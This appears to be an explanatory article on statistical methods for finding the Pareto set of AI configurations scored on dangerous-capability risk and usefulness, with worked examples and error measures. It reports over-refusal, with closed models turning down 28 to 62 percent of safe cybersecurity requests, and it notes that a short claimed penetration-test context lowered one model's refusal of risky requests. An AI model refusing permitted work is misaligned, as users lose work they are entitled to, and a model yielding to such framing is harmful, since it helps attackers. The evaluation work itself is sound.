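# Multi-objective ranking and selection for comparing AI configurations on risk and usefulness

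## Comparing AI configurations on two noisy measures

Multi-objective ranking and selection is a family of statistical methods for comparing a finite list of candidates on several measures at once, when each trial gives a noisy result and takes time or money. The methods determine which candidates to test next in order to find, with few mistakes, all the candidates that no rival matches or beats on every measure. Engineers developed them mainly for computer simulations. *An Introduction to Multiobjective Simulation Optimization* (Hunter, Applegate and colleagues, 2019) lists applications including liver allocation policies, plant breeding and aircraft spare parts.

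A developer choosing among versions of an AI system faces the same problem. The developer wants a version that does a lot of legitimate work and gives little help to someone intending harm, but these goals conflict because the same skill often serves both. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 430 cybersecurity tasks. Each task had three phases: explain a flaw in some software, demonstrate it, and build a working exploit. For the phases whose answers a program could check, the paper computed "safe utility", the share of acceptable requests on which a model succeeded, and "threat", the share of risky requests on which it succeeded.

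No model scored best on both measures. The three models with publicly downloadable weights had the highest safe utility (62 to 68 percent) but also the highest threat (59 to 64 percent). Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through the maker's service, had a threat score of zero because they refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a flaw. The same tendency to refuse led them to turn down between 28 and 62 percent of the safe requests. The scores alone can't settle which of the ten models is preferable, because that depends on how much danger someone will accept for how much use, but they can rule out some candidates.

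### Configurations and runs

A *configuration* is one candidate AI system as people would deploy it: a model with its prompt, tools, safeguards and settings. We compare configurations because the model alone is often a poor guide to the scores. In CyberDualEval, the Claude models worked inside one agent program, the GPT models inside another and the open-weight models inside a third. Saebo and colleagues left the reasoning effort at each provider's default, which differed from model to model, and capped every attempt at five million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The providers' content filters and automatic switches to a fallback model produced 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals recorded for closed models. Removing the filter without changing the model's weights would create a different configuration, very probably with a different threat score.

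*Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses "configuration" in much the same sense. Its configurations differ in base model, prompt, and decoding parameters, which are the settings that control how the model picks its next word.

A *run* is one scored trial of one configuration on one test item. In the simplest scoring, a run yields 1 for success and 0 for failure. A configuration's *risk score* is the true rate at which it succeeds at hazardous test tasks, so lower is better. Its *usefulness score* is the true rate at which it completes legitimate tasks, so higher is better. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, uses a similar pair of measures. It gives each model a risk score that weights more severe kinds of harm more heavily, and an over-refusal score, which is the share of benign prompts the model wrongly refuses.

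### Why an observed rate misses the true one

An evaluator never sees a true rate, only the fraction of successes in some number of runs. If the true rate is p and the evaluator makes n independent runs, the standard error of the observed rate, which is its typical distance from p, is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a configuration with a true risk score of 0.12 and 200 runs, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or about 0.023. Roughly 95 percent of the time, the observed rate will fall within about two standard errors of the true score, between 0.075 and 0.165. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

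*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population and defines the true score as the average over that population. The observed score differs from the true score because the draw may include unusually easy or hard questions, and because the model may answer the same question differently on another try. The variances from these two sources add. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, the model's inconsistency accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Asking each question many times can remove that part, but reducing the remaining third requires more questions.

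*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the data cannot establish a difference in generalized accuracy. For a risk score, the generalized rate is usually the one of interest, because a real attacker has no reason to stick to the benchmark's items.

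Even the generalized rate applies only to a particular kind of item. On a 50-task subset of CyberDualEval, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5 percent of risky requests. When Saebo and colleagues began the same requests with a sentence or two of context, such as a claim to be running a penetration test for a client, the rate fell to between 20.8 and 50.6 percent, depending on the context.

Converting a standard error to a 95 percent range relies on the normal approximation, which treats averages of many independent runs as following a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation can fail when risk scores are low. If a configuration has no successes, putting the observed rate in for p in the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a configuration with a true rate of 3 percent would have about a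 7 percent chance of no successes in 86 independent attempts, the number of checkable exploit phases in CyberDualEval.

### Fixed budget and fixed confidence

*Ranking and selection*, in its original form, is the problem of picking the best of a finite set of alternatives when sampling is the only way to estimate how good each one is. In *Review on Ranking and Selection*, Hong, Fan and Luo (2021) classify the procedures by what the user fixes in advance.

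Under a *fixed budget*, the evaluator sets the number or cost of runs in advance, and the procedure allocates the runs to make errors rare. Under *fixed confidence*, which simulation researchers call fixed precision, the evaluator sets the maximum probability of error in advance, and the procedure continues until it can stop within that limit. An evaluation with a release date and computing costs looks like a fixed-budget problem. A regulator who wants a stated error rate needs fixed confidence, and can't know in advance exactly how many runs that will take.

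Fixed-confidence selection requires an enormous number of runs when two alternatives have nearly equal means. If the means are exactly equal, which alternative looks better in the data is close to random, however long sampling continues. Bechhofer addressed this problem in 1954 with the indifference zone. The user chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, and the guarantee applies only when the best alternative leads by at least that much.

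### Dominance and the Pareto set

With two measures, there may be no single best configuration, so selection needs a different goal. One configuration *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It *strictly dominates* the other if it is better on every measure. As Hunter and colleagues define the term, it *weakly dominates* the other if it is only required to be at least as good on every measure, so two identical configurations weakly dominate each other. The *Pareto set* consists of the configurations that no other candidate dominates.

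Five invented configurations, which will serve from here on, make this concrete.

| Configuration | Risk score | Usefulness score | Dominated by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | none |
| B | 0.12 | 0.62 | none |
| C | 0.25 | 0.75 | none |
| D | 0.15 | 0.58 | B |
| E | 0.40 | 0.60 | B and C |

The Pareto set is A, B and C. Usefulness and risk both increase from A to B to C, so the scores alone don't determine which of the three to choose. Someone could choose one by combining the two scores into a single weighted number or by setting a ceiling on risk. D is outside the set because B is both safer and more useful, though only by 3 points on risk and 4 on usefulness. E is outside it because C is better by 15 points on each measure. B also dominates E, but by only 2 points on usefulness.

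The definitions can give different Pareto sets when configurations tie on a measure. Suppose a sixth configuration had the same risk as B, 0.12, but a lower usefulness of 0.55. B dominates it, so it is outside the Pareto set. But no configuration on the list strictly dominates it, so a definition that excludes only strictly dominated configurations would keep it in. An exact copy of B would stay in the set alongside B under either definition.

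The literature uses both ordinary and strict dominance. Feldman and Hunter (2018), in *SCORE Allocations for Bi-objective Ranking and Selection*, use ordinary dominance and assume that no member of the Pareto set ties with any other candidate on either measure. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, require strict dominance. One reason is that a user who cares only about the measure on which two models tie has no performance grounds for discarding either. The other is that their procedure is guaranteed to stop only if every classification gap (the margin that decides whether a model belongs to the set) is above zero, and ordinary dominance needs extra assumptions to handle ties on single measures.

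Two true rates will seldom be exactly equal, but evaluators should expect risk scores to tie at or near zero when safeguards refuse nearly everything hazardous. The choice between ordinary and strict dominance then determines how many systems remain. For example, the five closed systems in CyberDualEval that completed no risky request all have an observed threat of zero. Ordinary dominance eliminates all of them except the one with the highest safe utility, whereas strict dominance keeps all five because no system can score below zero.

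### What 200 runs can and cannot show

Suppose an evaluator gives each of the five invented configurations 200 runs on hazardous items and 200 on legitimate ones, for 2,000 runs in all. Can the evaluator conclude from these runs that B dominates D?

The true difference in risk between B and D is 0.03. The standard error of the difference between two independent observed rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √((0.12 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 200), or about 0.034, which is larger than the true difference. By the normal approximation, B's observed risk is below D's with probability about 0.81. The true difference in usefulness is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.049, so B's observed usefulness is above D's with probability about 0.79. Because the risk and usefulness runs are separate, these probabilities can be multiplied, and B appears to dominate D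 about 64 percent of the time.

So D ends up in the estimated Pareto set in roughly a third of such evaluations, which is a wrongful inclusion. Leaving out a true member would be a wrongful exclusion. Because runs are counted in whole numbers, two counts out of 200 sometimes tie, here about 4 percent of the time on risk and 3 percent on usefulness. Allowing for ties changes the 64 percent to about 67 percent under ordinary dominance and 61 percent under strict dominance.

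E is easier to rule out than D. With the same 200 runs per measure, C appears to dominate E 99.9 percent of the time. About 73 runs per configuration on each measure would be enough for the data to show C dominating E with 95 percent probability, whereas showing B dominating D with the same probability takes about 1,070. An evaluator who gives every configuration the same number of runs must therefore either leave D unresolved or give E about fifteen times as many runs as it needs.

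Moving half of E's runs to B and D, split equally, raises the chance that B dominates D in the data from 64 to 69 percent, and lowers the chance that C dominates E from 99.9 to 99.1 percent. The change is worthwhile, but the small gain also shows that D will remain hard to classify however the 2,000 runs are divided.

In *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Objective Simulation Models*, Lee, Chew and colleagues (2004) worked out a similar comparison for five simulated designs with three measures each. They used the true means to search by brute force for the best division of 400 trials, which gave the two Pareto designs 142 and 105 trials and the worst design 35. An equal division needed 550 trials to meet the same standard, so the best division saved just over a quarter of the trials. The saving would differ for other sets of scores.

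An evaluator doesn't know the true scores, so practical procedures work in stages. They run every configuration a few times, estimate the scores, add runs where the estimates suggest they will help most, and then update the estimates. Early bad luck can send later runs to the wrong configurations. For example, if E happened to do well in its first twenty runs, a sensible procedure would keep testing it for a while.

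### From one best system to a Pareto set

The single-best problem is the older of the two by half a century. In the 1940s and 1950s, statisticians studying crop yields and drug treatments had tests that could show alternatives were not all equal. The natural next question, as Hong and colleagues recount, was which one was best. Paulson raised it in 1949, and Bechhofer and Gupta developed early procedures in the 1950s. Computer simulations that were easy to run changed the practice from the 1990s on, because their trials arrive one at a time, which allows a decision after each trial.

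Researchers comparing candidates on several measures at first looked for a single winner. In 1978, Dudewicz and Taneja had the user define the best candidate through a preference function, and in 2001, Butler, Morrice and Mullarkey combined the measures through a utility function. Lee and colleagues objected in 2004 that the winner depends heavily on one decision maker's preferences. It may no longer be a good choice if that person changes their mind or someone with different preferences makes the decision. They proposed reporting the whole Pareto set instead.

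Their procedure uses products like the one computed above for B and D. For each design, it adds up the probabilities that each rival dominates it, then assigns further trials where they will most reduce that sum for the designs that currently look best. The user had to know beforehand how many designs the Pareto set contains, which an AI evaluator would hardly ever know.

Later work dropped this requirement. A fuller version of the procedure, called MOCBA (multi-objective optimal computing budget allocation), appeared in 2010. Feldman and Hunter's method, which allows the two measures to be correlated, followed in 2018. Researchers mostly studied procedures with a fixed budget, and in 2019 Hunter and colleagues knew of only three works on fixed-precision procedures.

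Machine-learning researchers came to the problem from bandit theory, which studies how to sample among options with unknown payoffs. They call the task Pareto set identification and often use fixed confidence. In *Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification*, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023) point out that finding the exact set can take a very large number of samples. They study easier targets, such as finding at most a given number of the set's members, and try their method on Covid-19 vaccination strategies.

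Applications to language models followed in 2026. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) compares prompts for summarising news articles on two quality metrics, and generally finds better sets of prompts with adaptive allocation than with equal allocation. Xue and colleagues account for unequal costs per run and name accuracy and efficiency among their objectives. Shan and colleagues use human votes on which of two answers is better, separately for coding, mathematics and instruction-following. In one dataset, they find three models that no other model strictly dominates.

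None of the three uses a dangerous-capability score as an objective. CyberDualEval measures danger but doesn't allocate attempts adaptively. It gave each of its ten systems exactly one attempt at each of the same 1,290 phases, even the five systems that refused every risky phase.

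## What counts as a mistake in an estimated Pareto set

An estimated Pareto set can omit a true member such as B (a *wrongful exclusion*) or include a dominated configuration such as D (a *wrongful inclusion*). The usual measures differ considerably in how much weight they give each error.

### The probability of false selection

Write P for the true Pareto set and P̂ for the estimated one, meaning the configurations that no rival dominates in the observed rates. Zhao, Jin and Lee (2022), in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Objective Ranking and Selection Under Bernoulli Distribution*, define the two errors for trials that end in success or failure, as the runs here do. In slightly different notation, the events are:

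- X (wrongful exclusion): for at least one configuration in P, some rival dominates it in the observed rates.
- I (wrongful inclusion): for at least one configuration outside P, no rival dominates it in the observed rates.

The *probability of false selection* is the probability that at least one of these events happens:

PFS = Pr(P̂ ≠ P) = Pr(X ∪ I) = Pr(X) + Pr(I) − Pr(X ∩ I).

The last term matters because the errors often occur together. Suppose an unlucky evaluation gives B an observed risk of 0.16 and usefulness of 0.57, while D's observed rates equal its true ones, 0.15 and 0.58. D then appears to dominate B, so the estimated set wrongly includes D and excludes B.

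A single bad score can cause both errors. Suppose every observed rate is accurate except B's usefulness, which is measured as 0.49 instead of 0.62. A now appears to dominate B, since A is safer and scores one point higher on usefulness, so B drops out of the estimated set. D enters the set because B was the only configuration that dominated it, and B no longer beats D on usefulness.

With 200 runs per configuration on each measure, the normal approximation gives about a 5 percent chance of a wrongful exclusion and about a 35 percent chance of a wrongful inclusion. Both errors occur together about 4 percent of the time. The probability of false selection is therefore about 36 percent, and nearly all of it comes from D.

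The imbalance arises because a rival must look at least as good as B on both measures to exclude B from the estimated set, while D needs to look better than B on only one to be included. D looks better than B on both measures about 4 percent of the time, but on exactly one about 32 percent of the time. With more measures, D has more chances to look better than B on at least one, and a rival must look at least as good as B on more of them to exclude it.

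### Two numbering schemes for the same errors

Many papers call these errors Type I and Type II, but which is which varies from paper to paper. Zhao and colleagues use Type I for wrongful exclusion and Type II for wrongful inclusion, as do Lee, Chew and Teng in *Integration of Statistical Selection with Search Mechanism for Solving Multiobjective Simulation-Optimization Problems* (2006) and *Finding the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Simulation Models* (2007).

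The confusion centres on *Finding the non-dominated Pareto set for multi-objective simulation models* (Lee, Chew and colleagues, 2010), which presented the fuller MOCBA procedure. *Multi-objective Ranking and Selection* (Applegate, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) reports that this article calls wrongful inclusion Type I and wrongful exclusion Type II. *A multiobjective stochastic simulation optimization algorithm* (Rojas Gonzalez, Jalali and Van Nieuwenhuyse) cites the same article for the opposite numbering. The article's abstract describes both errors without numbering them. The 2006 and 2007 papers, which share three of its four authors, make the second numbering more likely but don't settle it.

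Applegate and colleagues use the terms "misclassification by exclusion" and "misclassification by inclusion", as Hunter and colleagues did in their 2019 introduction. Rojas Gonzalez, Branke and Van Nieuwenhuyse (2022) also use these terms in *Bi-objective Ranking and Selection Using Stochastic Kriging*. Anyone comparing error rates across papers should first check how each paper defines them.

### Counting the misclassified configurations

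The probability of false selection is all or nothing. A set with one barely dominated extra member counts as false, and so does a set that gets every configuration wrong. An alternative is the expected number of misclassified configurations:

M = Σ Pr(i ∉ P̂) over i in P, plus Σ Pr(k ∈ P̂) over k outside P.

For the five configurations, M is about 0.40, of which D contributes about 0.345, B about 0.046, and A, C and E together less than 0.01. M is larger than the probability of false selection because an evaluation in which D replaces B counts twice in M.

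The two measures can differ greatly on long lists. If an evaluator compares 100 configurations and has an independent 2 percent chance of misclassifying each, the expected number of mistakes is only 2, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. *Bayesian multi-objective optimization for stochastic simulators* (2022) uses the share of candidates misclassified, which averages 2 percent for that list and 8 percent for the five configurations here.

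All these figures depend on knowing the true scores. In 2006, Lee and colleagues worked from the other direction. They took the data as given, treated the true scores as uncertain, and computed for each candidate i an index of how likely it is that no rival dominates it:

ψᵢ = Π [1 − Pr(j dominates i)], multiplied over all rivals j.

The sum of ψᵢ over the candidates left out estimates the number of wrongful exclusions, and the sum of 1 − ψᵢ over the candidates kept estimates the number of wrongful inclusions. Lee and colleagues use these sums as upper limits on the probability of making each error at least once, which works because an expected count can't be smaller than the probability that the count is above zero. The product treats the comparisons with different rivals as independent, although they aren't quite, since all of them involve i's own scores.

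### Opportunity cost

Counting mistakes gives the same weight to keeping D, which B beats by 3 or 4 points, as to keeping E, which C beats by 15 points on each measure. The *expected opportunity cost* accounts for the size of each mistake. With a single measure, the opportunity cost is the value of the best candidate minus the value of the one chosen. A Pareto set has no single best member, so in 2007 Lee and colleagues compared each misclassified candidate with a *reference design*, a rival chosen to show how far the candidate is from the correct side of the boundary between the set and the other candidates.

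They assume that lower is better on every measure, so usefulness must be converted to a failure rate (1 minus usefulness). μᵢₖ is candidate i's true value on measure k. The steps are as follows.

1. Rescale each measure so that the best candidate on the list scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Here risk runs from 0.05 to 0.40 and the failure rate from 0.25 to 0.50, so the procedure divides differences in risk by 0.35 and differences in usefulness by 0.25.
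2. For a dominated candidate i in the estimated set, find the rival j with the largest value of minₖ(μᵢₖ − μⱼₖ). This is the rival that beats i by the widest margin on the measure where i comes closest. The cost is the sum of i's shortfalls against that rival on all measures.
3. For a true member i missing from the estimated set, find the rival j with the smallest value of maxₖ(μⱼₖ − μᵢₖ). This is the rival that would dominate i with the least deterioration in i. The cost is the sum of i's leads over that rival, counting only the measures on which i is ahead.

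The reference for D is B, and keeping D gives a loss of 0.03/0.35 + 0.04/0.25, or about 0.25. The reference for E is C, not B, because B leads E by only 2 points on usefulness. Keeping E gives a loss of 0.15/0.35 + 0.15/0.25, or about 1.03. If the estimated set leaves out A, the reference is B, which would dominate A if A were 7 points riskier. The loss is then 0.07/0.35 = 0.20.

Lee and colleagues describe the cost of an inclusion as the minimum a candidate must move to become non-dominated, but the formula gives more than that. D would escape B's dominance by improving slightly more than 3 points on risk alone, whereas the formula also adds the 4 points of usefulness.

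With noisy data, the procedure replaces each shortfall with its expected value times the probability that the candidate is also behind on the other measures. It then averages the results separately for the estimated set and the rejected candidates. In a test with 25 designs and three measures, Lee and colleagues found that equal allocation kept the loss from missed designs fairly low but left a very high loss from dominated designs in the set. The five configurations show the same pattern. When each one's loss is multiplied by its chance of misclassification, the total is about 0.10, of which D accounts for roughly 0.085.

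The rescaling deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it sets an exchange rate between risk and usefulness that nobody chose. Dividing risk by 0.35 and usefulness by 0.25 makes one point of risk count for only about 0.7 points of usefulness. That rate depends on E, which has the highest risk on the list. Without E, risk would run from 0.05 to 0.25, one point of risk would count for 1.25 points of usefulness, and the penalty for keeping D would rise from 0.25 to 0.31, although B and D had not changed. For AI configurations, it would be better to fix the scales before testing, with reasons someone is prepared to defend.

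### Hypervolume lost

*Hypervolume* is the size of the region that a set of candidates dominates, measured out to a chosen reference point. With two measures it is an area. Taking the worst possible scores, risk 1 and usefulness 0, as the reference point, the area for A, B and C is

H(P) = 0.07 × 0.50 + 0.13 × 0.62 + 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.678.

Each term is a range of risk multiplied by the best usefulness available at that risk. The hypervolume lost is H(P) − H(P̂), with both computed from true scores. Losing C lowers the hypervolume by about 0.098, and losing A lowers it by 0.035. Losing B lowers it by only about 0.016, because A and C cover most of what B covers.

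Keeping D or E adds no loss, since a dominated candidate does not change the area. The expected loss over the whole evaluation is just under 0.001, even though the estimated set is wrong more than a third of the time.

The choice of reference point can also hide a wrongful exclusion. If an evaluator instead uses the worst scores on the list, risk 0.40 and usefulness 0.50, then excluding A carries no penalty because A's usefulness is also 0.50, even though A is the safest of the five configurations.

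One remedy is to compare the area under the estimated scores with the area under the true ones, counting differences in both directions. *Bayesian multi-objective optimization for stochastic simulators* uses this measure alongside the misclassification rate, and the two can rank methods in opposite orders. On one of its nine test problems, choosing test points at random misclassified 0.71 percent of candidates, while a method that repeatedly merges the two objectives into one score misclassified 1.55 percent. But random choice had about three times the error in area.

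### Where the measures disagree

Ondes and Hunter (2025) report in *Global Multi-Objective Simulation Optimization* that optimisation researchers have more than one hundred ways to judge a returned set when there is no noise, but far fewer made for noisy problems. They propose taking the larger of two distances, one for wrongful exclusion and one for wrongful inclusion. The exclusion distance is roughly how far the best remaining substitute falls short of the excluded member. The inclusion distance is roughly how much a dominated candidate would have to improve, on whichever measure is easier, to stop being dominated. They designed this method for problems with a continuous range of options, but it also applies to a short list.

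The table applies each measure to six possible outcomes. The opportunity costs use the rescaled scores, and the other columns use the original scores. The opportunity cost in the last row is the sum of the costs of its two errors.

| Mistake | Misclassified | Opportunity cost | Hypervolume lost | Larger distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A left out | 1 | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| B left out | 1 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.12 |
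| C left out | 1 | 0.52 | 0.098 | 0.13 |
| D kept | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.03 |
| E kept | 1 | 1.03 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B left out, D kept | 2 | 0.49 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

Keeping E is twice as bad as losing C when measured by opportunity cost. When measured by hypervolume, keeping E is harmless and losing C is the worst mistake in the table. The results differ because hypervolume measures what a well-informed chooser could still get from the set, and such a chooser would never take E. Opportunity cost also covers what a chooser might get by mistake.

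In the last row, the estimated set has lost B and also includes D. Adding D is a second error, so it doubles both the error count and the opportunity cost. But D is a decent substitute for B, so including it halves the hypervolume lost and cuts the distance from 0.12 to 0.04. The set with two errors is better than the set with one for someone who wants a moderately safe and moderately useful system.

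### Whether wrongful inclusion should count for more

When one of the measures is risk, it seems natural to treat wrongful inclusion as the graver error. The argument needs four premises:

1. A wrongly included configuration has a rival that is at least as safe and at least as useful, so nobody gains by deploying it in place of that rival.
2. People use the estimated set as a shortlist, so somebody may well deploy it.
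3. The added risk falls largely on outsiders who had no part in the choice, and some of the harm may be irreversible.
4. A wrongful exclusion costs only usefulness. The developer and its customers bear that cost, and further testing can put the configuration back.

If all four hold, an evaluator should minimise a weighted count of errors, where the weight on each wrongful inclusion (w_I) is larger than the weight on each wrongful exclusion (w_X).

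The shortlist premise is a stronger assumption than it looks. D usually enters the set because the observations understate its risk or overstate its usefulness relative to B's. When the error is in risk, a cautious developer may choose D over B for a safety advantage that doesn't exist.

Dominated configurations differ, however, in how much worse they are than the configurations that dominate them. Deploying D in place of B adds 3 points of risk, while deploying E in place of C adds 15. A dominated configuration may also be no riskier than the one that dominates it. For example, A would dominate a configuration with a risk of 0.05 and a usefulness of 0.40, but deploying that configuration instead of A would add no risk.

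Excluding a configuration can increase risk as well as reduce usefulness, so the argument fails. Excluding C reduces only usefulness, since people who can't have C may move to B, which is safer. But if A is excluded, a developer who would have chosen it will probably take B, which raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.12. That increase of 0.07 is more than twice the increase from mistaking D for an alternative to B. Customers who find the remaining options unsuitable may also turn to a system that the evaluation team hasn't tested.

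So the evaluator should weight each mistake by the risk it is likely to add, rather than by its type. This will sometimes mean being strict about inclusion, as with E, and sometimes mean keeping a very safe configuration in the set even when the data suggest that another dominates it. The evaluator must then estimate what people will choose instead, which is harder than counting errors.

If an evaluator does weight the two kinds of error, the index ψᵢ shows what the weights do. Keeping candidate i has an expected cost of w_I(1 − ψᵢ), and dropping it has an expected cost of w_X ψᵢ. Keeping it is therefore better when

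ψᵢ > w_I / (w_I + w_X).

With equal weights the threshold is 0.5, the cut-off Lee and colleagues give for keeping both errors small. Suppose 200 runs per measure return exactly the true scores. Then ψ for D is about 0.34, so D stays out. If wrongful exclusion counted three times as much as wrongful inclusion, the threshold would fall to 0.25 and the same data would put D in the set. If wrongful inclusion counted three times as much as wrongful exclusion, the threshold would rise to 0.75, which A, B and C would still easily exceed.

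Lee and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which adds candidates in descending order of ψ and stops before the estimated number of wrongful inclusions exceeds a preset limit. An evaluator worried mainly about wrongful inclusions could use this rule without choosing weights, but it does not limit how many true members it leaves out.

### A correct set with misleading scores

Someone can still choose the wrong system from an estimated Pareto set with no classification errors. For example, a developer who would give up 1.2 points of usefulness to avoid one point of risk would rank configurations by usefulness − 1.2 × risk. On the true scores, B ranks first with 0.476, followed by C with 0.450 and A with 0.440.

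Now suppose that C's observed risk is 0.22 instead of 0.25, which is about one standard error too low at 200 runs, and that every other score is accurate. The estimated set is still exactly A, B and C, so the misclassification count, the opportunity cost and the hypervolume lost (measured on true scores) are all zero. But C now scores 0.486, so the developer picks it and accepts a true risk of 0.25 instead of B's 0.12.

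Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, calls this "error by selection" and treats it as a third kind of error, alongside exclusion and inclusion. If a set contains both a dominated option and the one that dominates it, noise can even lead the chooser to pick the dominated one.

Branke's proposed measure imitates the choice. It draws many possible preferences, lets each pick the option that looks best on the estimated scores, and averages the true value of the picks:

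(1/m) Σ U(t_j(i), λᵢ), summed over m preferences λᵢ.

Here U is a score to minimise, t is an option's true performance, and j(i) is the option that looks best under preference λᵢ. In a small example, Branke raised the noise level from 0.01 to 0.2. The ordinary version of the measure, computed from observed scores, fell from 12.75 to 7.06, a false improvement caused by lucky errors that made options seem better than they were. The new version rose from 12.96 to 13.41, correctly showing that the choices had got worse. Because the new version requires the true scores, researchers can use it to compare methods on test problems, but an evaluator can't compute it for a real set of AI systems.

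Branke adds that removing an apparently non-dominated option can help when its scores are very uncertain, because its true values may be much worse than predicted. For example, an evaluator might remove a configuration that has had only twenty hazardous runs and no successes. If the configuration truly belongs to the Pareto set, removing it is a wrongful exclusion by every definition above, but it may still be the better decision until more runs are available.

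## How fast misclassification becomes rare as runs are added

More runs make all of these mistakes rarer, but some fall faster than others. At 200 runs per configuration on each measure, D wrongly enters the estimated Pareto set about 35 percent of the time and wrongly pushes B out about 4 percent of the time. The second error becomes rarer much faster than the first as runs are added. These rates can be compared using *large deviations theory*, which studies how quickly the probability of a misleading average falls as data are added. Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, used it to divide runs among alternatives when the goal is to find a single winner, and later work on Pareto sets builds on their approach.

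### Errors that shrink exponentially

For a fixed division of the runs, the probability of a given error behaves roughly like exp(−R × n), where n is the total number of runs and R is the *decay rate*. The exact definition is a limit:

R = lim −(1/n) log Pr(error), as n grows without bound.

If the decay rate is positive, the probability of misclassification falls quickly as runs are added. Doubling the runs roughly squares that probability, so 1 in 10 becomes about 1 in 100, whereas it reduces a standard error by only 29 percent.

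When several errors are possible, the one whose probability decays most slowly soon accounts for nearly all misclassifications. If two errors have decay rates of 0.002 and 0.004, the slower one is about 55 times as likely as the faster after 2,000 runs. The number of possible errors matters much less. Zhao and colleagues show that the probability of false selection is at most h + h|P| − 2|P| times the probability of the most likely pairwise error, where h is the number of configurations and |P| is the number in the Pareto set. For the five invented configurations, this multiplier is 14, which raises the number of runs needed by a fixed amount but doesn't change the decay rate.

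So the overall probability of misclassification decays at the same rate as the probability of the error that becomes rare most slowly. In this theory, the best division of runs makes this rate as large as possible.

### The decay rate for one pair on one measure

Suppose B's true risk is 0.12 and D's is 0.15. For D to look safer, the two observed rates have to meet somewhere and cross. The probability that a configuration with true rate q shows an observed rate near m after k runs is roughly exp(−k × I(m)), where

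I(m) = m log(m/q) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − q)).

I(m) is zero when m equals q and grows as m moves away from q. The two configurations' runs are independent, so the probability that both estimates land near m is the product of their separate probabilities. Nearly all the probability of a crossing comes from the value of m that makes this product largest. With equal numbers of runs, B and D are most likely to cross at about 0.134, where B's estimated risk is 1.4 points too high and D's is 1.6 points too low.

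Putting the best m back into the product gives the decay rate for the pair. Glynn and Juneja derived it for a single measure, and Zhao and colleagues apply it to each measure in turn. If the true rates are p and q, and the two configurations receive fractions a and b of all runs on this measure, then

G = −(a + b) log[ p^w q^(1−w) + (1 − p)^w (1 − q)^(1−w) ], with w = a/(a + b).

When both configurations get x runs, the exponent G × n simplifies to

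−2x log[ √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ].

The case p = 0 confirms the formula. The error probability is then (1 − q)^x, which is the chance that the riskier configuration has no successes. With q = 0.03 and 86 runs, this is 7 percent, matching the chance found earlier that an unsafe configuration looks perfectly safe.

The normal approximation has a shorter formula, (p − q)² / (2(p(1 − p)/a + q(1 − q)/b)). For B and D the two formulas agree to within about 0.2 percent. They diverge when rates are close to 0 or 1, as hazardous-task scores often are. Glynn and Juneja calculated the best shares of runs for finding the alternative with the lowest success rate when the three rates are 0.92, 0.99 and 0.99. The correct formula gives the first alternative 49 percent of the runs, but the normal formula gives it 66 percent. With rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the two answers differ by 0.1 percentage points.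 Averaging runs in batches so that they look more normal does not help, because batching multiplies every decay rate by the same factor and leaves the correct shares unchanged.

### Why exclusion errors fade faster

D pushes B out of the estimated set only if both orderings flip. The measures use separate runs, so the two probabilities multiply and the exponents add. On a measure where the rival is already better, nothing has to flip and that measure contributes zero. In symbols, the decay rate for rival l falsely dominating configuration i is

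Σ G over the measures on which i is truly better than l.

One flip is enough to make B's dominance of D disappear from the data. With many runs, the probability of at least one flip is close to the probability of the more likely flip, so its decay rate is the smallest G over the measures.

With x runs per configuration on each measure, the exponents for B and D are as follows.

| Event | Calculation | Exponent |
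| --- | --- | --- |
| D looks safer than B | −2x log(0.999034) | 0.00193x |
| D looks more useful than B | −2x log(0.999166) | 0.00167x |
| D appears to dominate B | sum of the two | 0.00360x |
| B no longer appears to dominate D | smaller of the two | 0.00167x |

Once x is large, the exclusion error becomes ten times less likely with about 640 more runs per configuration on each measure, and the inclusion error with about 1,380 more. With five configurations and two measures, x is a tenth of the total number of runs, so the decay rates per run of the whole evaluation are 0.00036 for the exclusion error and 0.00017 for the inclusion error.

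The difference between the sum and the minimum grows with the number of measures. A third measure on which B was also better would add a third term to the exclusion exponent. It could only lower the inclusion exponent or leave it unchanged.

A Pareto member is not always harder to misplace than a dominated configuration. A single flip in the risk comparison would make A appear dominated by B, because B is already more useful. A is hard to misplace because the risk gap between them is wide, which makes the exponent for that flip 0.0165x, ten times D's.

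### Several possible dominators

D is a simple case because only B dominates it. A configuration with several dominators enters the estimated set only if none of them dominates it in the estimated scores. Each of these outcomes depends partly on the configuration's own scores, so they are not independent, and multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer.

Zhao and colleagues bound the decay rate instead. For a dominated configuration k, let e(l) be the smallest G against rival l, or zero if l does not dominate k. The decay rate for k's wrongful inclusion then lies between

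the largest e(l) and the sum of all the e(l).

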